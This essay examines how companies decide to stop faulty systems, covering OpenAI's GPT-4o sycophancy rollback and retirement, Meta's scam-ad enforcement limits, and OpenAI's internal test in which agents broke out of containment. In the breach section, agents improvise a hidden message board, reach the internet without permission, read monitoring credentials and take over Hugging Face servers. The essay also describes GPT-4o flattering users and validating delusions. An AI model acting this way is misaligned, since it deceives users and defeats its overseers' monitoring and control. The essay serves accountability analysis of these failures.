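The best evidence that OpenAI kept this commitment would be a decision to hold back an update because of testers' misgivings, even though users had liked it in trials. The public could easily never learn of such a decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written three months after the rollback, noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also listed as an open question who had authorised the April launch.

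Later models seem to have improved. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. This is evidence of better training and testing, which OpenAI had also promised, but it doesn't show whether the company would follow its testers or its metrics when the two conflict.

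The nearest thing to a public test is the "adult mode" that OpenAI announced in October 2025, which would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Warnings can stop a product that the chief executive has publicly backed, but OpenAI also had commercial and technical reasons to stop. Investors had objected, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the tool for keeping minors out had an error rate of 12%.

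Outsiders also have trouble checking a model themselves, because it can change after they test it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds in conversations involving delusions, tested the same developer access point twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

The pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition from other laboratories and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives managers a reason to trust the same kind of measure they were wrong to trust in April, even though it doesn't break the promise.

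### The model that users wanted back

GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the April rollback. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback fixed the behavior that users were mocking, but hundreds of millions of people went on using a model with a milder form of the same fault.

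OpenAI made a fuller correction in August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. GPT-4o came back for subscribers. In October, Altman said publicly that the model was harming some users, and promised paying adults that they could keep it for the time being.

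OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the demand, since only subscribers could choose the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, points out that 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

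People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. A judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the suits forced the company to act. The timing fits that explanation, because the suits meant OpenAI could expect to pay for more of the harm, but it fits OpenAI's explanation equally well, because retiring a model costs less when few customers still use it. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

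The protests are also evidence that losing GPT-4o hurt some users. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and a former family therapist feared that removing it could itself lead to deaths. A company that weighs only the risk of lawsuits against subscription revenue overlooks much of the benefit to users as well as much of the harm. Nobody has good figures for either, so it is unclear whether OpenAI kept the model too long. The case for retiring the model earlier rests mainly on the severity of the alleged harms and the availability of a model that outside testers judged safer.

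### Meta's limits on acting against scam advertisements

OpenAI's fault at least embarrassed the company, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned money directly from its own. Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal documents showed Meta banning advertisers only when those systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold could keep advertising but paid higher rates. The Reuters series is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

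The 95% threshold implies a judgement about two kinds of mistake. Banning an advertiser is right when

p × harm from leaving a fraudster in place > (1 − p) × harm from banning an honest business

At 95% certainty the odds of fraud are 19 to 1, so a 95% threshold for bans is right only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a missed fraudster. That ratio is hard to justify for investment scams, because a single one can take someone's savings. Wrongful bans also do harm, since a small shop may depend on its advertisements, and if the threshold were 70%, up to three in ten of the advertisers near it would be honest. Meta also had milder options than a ban, such as checking the advertiser's identity.

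The documents described a second limit. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. Even if the team had reached its limit by blocking only those advertisements, without blocking any honest business by mistake, it could have removed only about 4% of that income.

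Meta loses revenue from fraudsters when it stops advertising their scams, but society loses nothing of value. Meta's cost C in the decision rule was therefore larger than society's, and Meta bore only a small share of the harm. One document contained a forecast of regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. According to another, the income from the riskier scams every six months almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

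Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He denied that the company acted only when forced. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that the charge on suspect advertisers had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. The fall in reports may reflect fewer scams, but it may also reflect users giving up on reporting, since an internal document from 2023 estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

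The second Reuters report, from December 2025, describes a special team at Meta that roughly halved the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue coming from scams and other banned content, from 19% to 9%, in the second half of 2024. According to a document, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and follow-up from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

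Larger penalties changed Meta's decision in Taiwan. Regulators there told the company to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% over the following year, although it had also introduced other measures. Meta ran its own tests in places with mandatory verification and attributed an immediate fall of up to 29% to the requirement. It also found that its systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, so some of the harm moved to places where Meta still bore little of it.

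Legal pressure has since grown elsewhere. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements, according to its Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. In a separate case, Meta and the Consumer Federation of America are disputing how far such advertisements are covered by Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) quotes the federation's argument that the law does not give Meta sweeping immunity. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's additional argument that its terms of service never promised to keep all misleading content from users.

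On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be nearly $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. That is about ten times the penalties Meta had expected and more than the $7 billion a year it was earning from the riskiest scam advertisements. Few companies pay the maximum, so Meta's expected fine is smaller.

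### When commercial pressure speeds correction

Commercial incentives can also make a company fix a system faster than any regulator would, because a company that depends on subscribers has good reason to fix what they complain about. OpenAI began its rollback four days after the update started going out, without a court order or an investigation. It then published a frank account that the programmer Simon Willison compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage (2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

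The rollback is strong evidence that the claim holds in a favourable case. The fault was obvious, the people who noticed it were customers with a public platform, and a working older version was available. In the August reversal, OpenAI again responded to customers by restoring a model with known problems within 24 hours, faster than it had withdrawn the April update. Both times, commercial pressure led the company to act quickly on what its most vocal customers wanted.

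Companies have much less incentive to help people whose complaints are unlikely to lose them money or users. Internal documents from 2022 show that Meta concentrated its limited anti-fraud staff on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. A Canadian air force recruiter whose hacked account was promoting a cryptocurrency scam had no such influence. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. By the time the company took it down, at least five of her military colleagues had lost money.

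## Who can stop a system, and do they use that power?

A company with good reason to switch off a faulty system still needs someone who is allowed to do it. Decision rights are the rules for who may pause, stop or restart a system, and they can be unclear in three ways. In the invented benefits office, the contract might let the supplier change the software and the manager hire clerks, but give nobody the right to suspend the checks. Or the manager might assume that the IT department will suspend them, while the IT department waits for the manager. Or the manager might suspend them, and a minister who promised savings might switch them back on within days.

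Giving the power to more people doesn't necessarily help. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Several people see a problem that any one of them could fix. Fixing it costs the volunteer c, and everyone gains b if at least one person does it, where b is larger than c. Someone alone will always act, but in a group of n people each would rather leave it to another. If everyone acts with the same probability q, a person has no reason to prefer acting to waiting when the cost equals the benefit times the chance that nobody else acts:

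c = b × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

The chance that nobody at all acts is then

(1 − q)^n = (c ÷ b)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

Suppose a team that stops a test loses 30% of what it would gain by averting the harm. Game theory predicts that a single responsible team will always stop the test. With two teams, the chance that neither stops it is 9%, and with five, the chance that none does is 22%. People did somewhat better in laboratory experiments that Goeree, Holt and Smith published in 2017. Individuals held back more in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the theory. The theory also assumes that everyone knows about the problem and knows they are allowed to fix it, and either assumption could be false in a large company.

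### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No public product was involved, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Some agents looked elsewhere for the answers to the test, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied some of its private code and data.

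OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the breach, that an agent was using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service, and that agents were accessing the internet without permission. Escalation apparently failed, because the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the activity, what the team made of it or whether it told anyone.

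The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". They had found the activity and its source, so the pathway failed at the deciding step, or perhaps at the interpreting step. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so staff could easily have mistaken an attack on the company's own network for part of the exercise.

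The word "advised" leaves it unclear who would have made the decision if the staff had recommended a stop. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop the run, thought the decision belonged to the researchers, or had the authority and judged the risk to be small, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

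On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline within hours, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI reported one of the flaws to the software's maker. The response was quick, but the leaders in charge didn't know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, so they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' tendency to compromise it. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect.

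OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the technical report, contrasts what the leaders of the response knew in July with what the internal team had seen in May. The gap was narrower and more awkward than this suggests, because the company's own responders had traced the message board on 27 June, eight days before the incident opened, and this hadn't reached the leaders either. A rule that only told research teams to warn the security team would not have closed this gap.

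### The decision to restart

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were back on the internet, and later on 8 July they rebuilt their message board. The correction pathway had now failed at the step of verifying the repair. The first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses after the rebuild failed, so a quick check could have suggested that the repair was holding, although the attempts were also evidence that something in the system was still trying to connect to the outside.

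This restart matters more than the decision of 27 June. Halting one run in June would not have changed the model, which had already trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI did interrupt its cybersecurity tests in early July, but the breach still happened because the company resumed them without diagnosing the main problem. The company doesn't say who approved the restart or what they had to establish first. Halting training in late May might have done more, because OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model.

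The breach ran from 11 to 13 July without OpenAI detecting it. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. They connected their agents to the breach on 20 July, after Hugging Face confirmed that stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched its own investigation. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI took about a day to move from detection to action.

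Even after OpenAI decided to stop, it took time to shut everything down. It reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Delay can also make a system harder to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. There is no sign that the agents used the credentials to disable the monitoring, but an intruder with more time and a reason to hide might have.

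OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have". The summary's wording is easier to defend. Pausing one internal test for a few days does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so by the expected-harm rule even a small probability of serious trouble would have justified a pause on 27 June.

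### Whether pressure to release played a part

WIRED first published claims by staff that pressure to ship contributed to the breach. The New York Times later saw emails that are consistent with those claims. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's republication of the Times story, reports that two employees wrote to top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

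*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, reports that a company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He also acknowledged that it had to improve faster. The summary relays employees' accounts that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't closely involved. If so, there were people with the authority to act on the emails, and it looks more likely that they decided to carry on than that nobody was in charge.

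These emails are better evidence than later recollections, and the weakness they described was real. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the tests in which the breach occurred. But the emails don't show that the staff on call on 27 June were thinking about a release date. The model that did most of the damage had none, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, took part in the same tests.

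Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had also been taking security concerns to senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Their concerns were largely about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they are evidence of how leaders treated warnings in general, but only weak evidence of why this warning failed.

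Investigators may be able to establish more. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. It warns that talk of "rogue" agents shifts attention from the management decisions that shaped the model's surroundings to the model itself. The warning fits the events of June and July, when people repeatedly had information and chose what to do with it. The outside review of the agents' behaviour doesn't cover most of those choices, which came before 7 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only.

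Regulators had no obvious power to step in while the tests were running. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never put the research model on the market. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol may complicate that argument, since OpenAI sells versions of it, but a duty to report incidents afterwards would not have stopped the tests.

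### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

To address unclear authority, OpenAI plans a new protocol that defines which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Because it includes restarts, the protocol would cover the decision of 7 July as well as that of 27 June.

The most specific change is a time limit. OpenAI has connected software that reads models' written reasoning and actions to a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued despite an unresolved question,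 which under the new rule should stop a run.

Pausing the agents within an hour of a flag would have been fast enough in July, because they took almost 13 hours to get from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible but flatters OpenAI, because it improved the monitoring after learning what these agents did. The improvement is also to detection, which had already worked twice.

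Whether the new rule would have changed the decision on 27 June depends on details OpenAI was still settling when it described the plan. The alert that day came from a network security tool. The 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the company was still developing its severity levels. If staff had classed the alert as routine because agents in a hacking test are expected to attack things, the rule would not have applied. The rule also gives the duty to "those teams" as a group, so each might wait for another to act, although the promised decision rights could fix this by naming one person per shift.

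In August, OpenAI was also still building software to find and halt tests across the whole company, and a mechanism to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Without the search software, staff may not find everything they have decided to stop, as happened with the version that turned up on 29 July. A new layer of monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing that the most capable training runs need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

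A count of pauses would be a poor measure of the rules, just as an override rate is a poor measure of reviewers. OpenAI could learn more by planting violations and timing how long the people on call take to pause the run, and by having another team recheck a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed as false. If one in ten of those alerts were genuine, the 30-minute limit would be pressuring people to dismiss alerts quickly.

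The hardest test of the power to pause a system is whether people can use it on something expensive, turn out to be wrong, and still be willing to use it again. The power works if an on-call engineer who halts a major training run over a false alarm keeps their standing and does the same thing the next time. Outsiders would need to see such a case, with the names removed. OpenAI has since held back a large training run, but its leaders made that decision under public scrutiny, so it doesn't show what a junior responder could do outside working hours.

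### The safety board that people could go around

OpenAI had a formal body for stopping releases years before the breach. The Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor, was supposed to review powerful new models before their public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval, and that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had used an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

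The journalist Keach Hagey reported further examples in 2025. Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Later, Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not said that.

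The board had the authority to refuse a release, but Microsoft could evidently launch a model without the board's approval. Such a board depends on the people it supervises to bring it their cases. Part of the remedy is a launch system that won't run without a recorded approval, so that nobody can skip the review by misunderstanding or misdescribing the rules. The board could still learn of a violation and let it pass, which is the problem Kokotajlo described.

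In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman that included the GPT-4 Turbo episode among its examples. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had written the memo at the directors' request and that most of its screenshots had come from Murati. He conceded that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. His testimony confirms that the directors received these allegations, but it is much weaker evidence that each one was true.

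### The directors who dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and its board owed its duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Formally, nobody could overrule the board. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Fortune (2024) describes the reversal as a display of the staff's collective power.

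The employees who reversed the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive had no vote on it, but they could threaten to quit and leave the directors in charge of an empty company. This made the board's legal power nearly useless that week. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A board in this position can dismiss a chief executive only if it first persuades enough of the employees who could quit, or arranges for the company to survive without them.

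A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors weren't trying to stop an AI system, so the episode doesn't show money defeating a safety decision. The review also found that they had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors gave staff very little explanation, so even employees who owned no shares had grounds to object. Giving anyone a power they never have to justify using would also create risks.

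The precedent matters for AI systems because it affects anyone who later holds the power to stop one. Suppose a committee believes that stopping a launch would avert $50 million of harm, that the stop would cost $10 million, and that executives would reverse it within a day seven times in ten. If a reversed stop averts nothing but still costs $2 million in disruption, the expected gain is 0.3 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = $10.6 million, down from $40 million. The stop is still worth making. But if each member also expects to lose their seat after a reversal, as most of the directors did in 2023, they may reasonably decide to save the power for something worse, and the launch will go ahead even though no one has overruled the committee.

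When the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, they secured a power for its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the non-profit's board, to halt model releases. That gives the committee outside support that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But the power concerns releases, and the research model that broke into Hugging Face was never going to be released. Below the committee, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI does not describe any earlier rule that put a particular person in charge of stopping an internal test.

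### Whether more procedure paralyses decisions

Most of the remedies above add rules, but *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that as regulation of AI grows, organisations may look better governed while losing practical control of their systems. In an automated lending system, for example, engineers, lawyers, compliance staff and data managers come to share responsibility, and no one is clearly able to intervene. According to Frimpong, the resulting problems are "authority paralysis", fragmented authority, more committees that are mainly for show, and dependence on outside suppliers.

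Frimpong builds this hypothesis from earlier theories of organisations, doesn't test it empirically, and doesn't claim that it holds in every organisation or under every set of rules. A test would compare how long similar organisations under lighter and heavier rules take to stop a faulty system. A simple correlation wouldn't be enough, since organisations with the most dangerous systems probably face both more rules and more trouble.

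The Hugging Face case offers the hypothesis little support. Little regulation applied to the tests, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff wanted to stop a run but were waiting for approval. On 27 June they quickly decided to let a run continue, and on 5 July they took a service offline the same day. There was some fragmentation, since only the people who had found the message board knew about it, but this happened without the layers of committees that Frimpong blames. OpenAI's new protocol could still cause paralysis if it requires several teams to agree before anyone may pause a run.

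The chance of stopping a system in time depends heavily on whether people must agree to stop it or agree to keep it running. If five people must approve a stop, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so within the hour, there is only a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five approve in time. If any one of them can stop the system alone, it will almost always be stopped in time. This also produces more false alarms. If each person would wrongly halt 2% of harmless runs, the five together would halt nearly 10% of them. A wrongful stop does little harm to an internal test that staff can resume the next morning. For a hospital system or a benefit payment, it can do serious harm, and a second opinion may be worth the delay.

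Nuclear power suggests that a heavily regulated system can still be stopped quickly. Control room operators can shut down a reactor without management's approval, and automatic systems will shut it down without human action. The demanding procedures apply to restarting it. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

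The comparison has limits, because reactor operators know from decades of engineering which readings require a shutdown. OpenAI's on-call staff had no comparable list of shutdown criteria on 27 June, and the company began writing one only after the breach.

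## How much evidence is needed before someone acts?

Anyone who writes a list of shutdown criteria has to decide how strong a warning must be before staff act on it. Wherever they set this threshold, staff will sometimes act on a false alarm and sometimes miss a real harm. With the same evidence, a lower threshold means fewer missed harms but more false alarms. Only better evidence can reduce both. Comparing the expected harm with the losses from acting gives a threshold in principle, but this requires a probability of harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that when the first warning arrives.

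### The side that must prove its case

When evidence is thin, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests of a medical chatbot and gets one dangerous answer. Everyone agrees that the chatbot should stay in service only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If a critic must prove that it is too dangerous, it stays in service, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would give at least one dangerous answer in 63% of 1,000-test trials. If the company must prove that it is safe enough, the same result takes it out of service, because one dangerous answer in 1,000 tests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.47%, well above the 0.1% limit.

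More tests could settle the matter, but the company usually has the system, the logs and the money for testing. If critics carry the burden of proof, the people least able to collect the evidence have to find it, and the company has little reason to look. Putting the burden on the company also has drawbacks, since useful systems have to wait and no amount of testing can prove that a system never fails.

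Even a spotless record proves less than people tend to expect. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a system that people use a million times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million clean tests.

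The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It assumes that the tests resemble real use and don't repeat one another. A thousand rewordings of the same question may provide little more evidence than one test.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

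O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated alerting the police. Summaries of its report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes it to the group. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the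 plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If so, the reviewers understood the warning, but it did not meet the company's standard of proof.

OpenAI's main reason for a high threshold is the privacy of its users, most of whom will never hurt anyone. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company also said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. BetaKit reports doubts about whether police have the expertise to evaluate much of what they would receive.

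These reasons have some merit because attackers are rare. To take invented figures, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with worrying descriptions of violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date might flag one attacker and 10 harmless users, while a looser rule might flag four attackers and 200 harmless users. The looser rule catches three more attackers but produces 190 more false reports, or about 63 for each extra attacker.

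Many people would accept that number of false reports to prevent a school shooting if each report led to a conversation with a trained officer, but they might not if it led to armed police at the door of a teenager in distress. The benefit also depends on how often the police prevent the attacks reported to them. If they prevented only one in ten, there would be more than 600 false reports for each attack prevented.

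### Judging the decision without hindsight

The warning looks clearer to anyone who knows about the shooting than it did in June 2025. Public opinion at the time was also partly against reporting users to the police. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threatening conversations to the police, and Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the anger that followed. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the family home over concerns about the shooter's mental health, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have made them take those concerns more seriously, or they might have filed it without taking further action.

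It is fairer to judge the old threshold only by what people knew before the shooting, but OpenAI's own conduct still counts against it. O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it had apparently found the rule too narrow before it knew the outcome of this case. Under the newer rule, staff can refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today, though hindsight may have influenced that judgement.

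If the judgement is right, OpenAI had another chance to catch its mistake when it loosened the rule. It could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had already banned for violence, but O'Leary mentions no such review. Using a new threshold only for future cases leaves earlier errors uncorrected.

The ban achieved little. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting repeat offenders missed. The company found it only after the police had released her name. OpenAI promised to strengthen that system, periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

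OpenAI's new rule for notifying the police still includes the word "imminent". *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says that the company notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The attack came eight months after the ban, and few people would call an attack that far away imminent. Whether the new rule would cover a similar case therefore depends on how loosely reviewers interpret the word. Outsiders can't judge this without figures on how many users OpenAI refers to the police, how many it considers referring but doesn't, and what happens afterwards.

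OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Evidently, a large number of reports can be managed when there is an organisation to sort them. But violent conversations are harder to sort, because a violent fantasy, unlike an abusive image, usually isn't itself evidence of a crime.

### The inquiries and lawsuits

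Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police, but OpenAI denies that it had a legal duty to do so. On 18 November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, which come from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia. According to McIntyre, the company argues that the American constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that a company has no duty to warn the police of impending violence.

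One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who under California law may have to protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even if the court accepted the comparison, it might not help the plaintiffs much, because California's statute on therapists refers to a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, which is close to what OpenAI looked for under its old rule.

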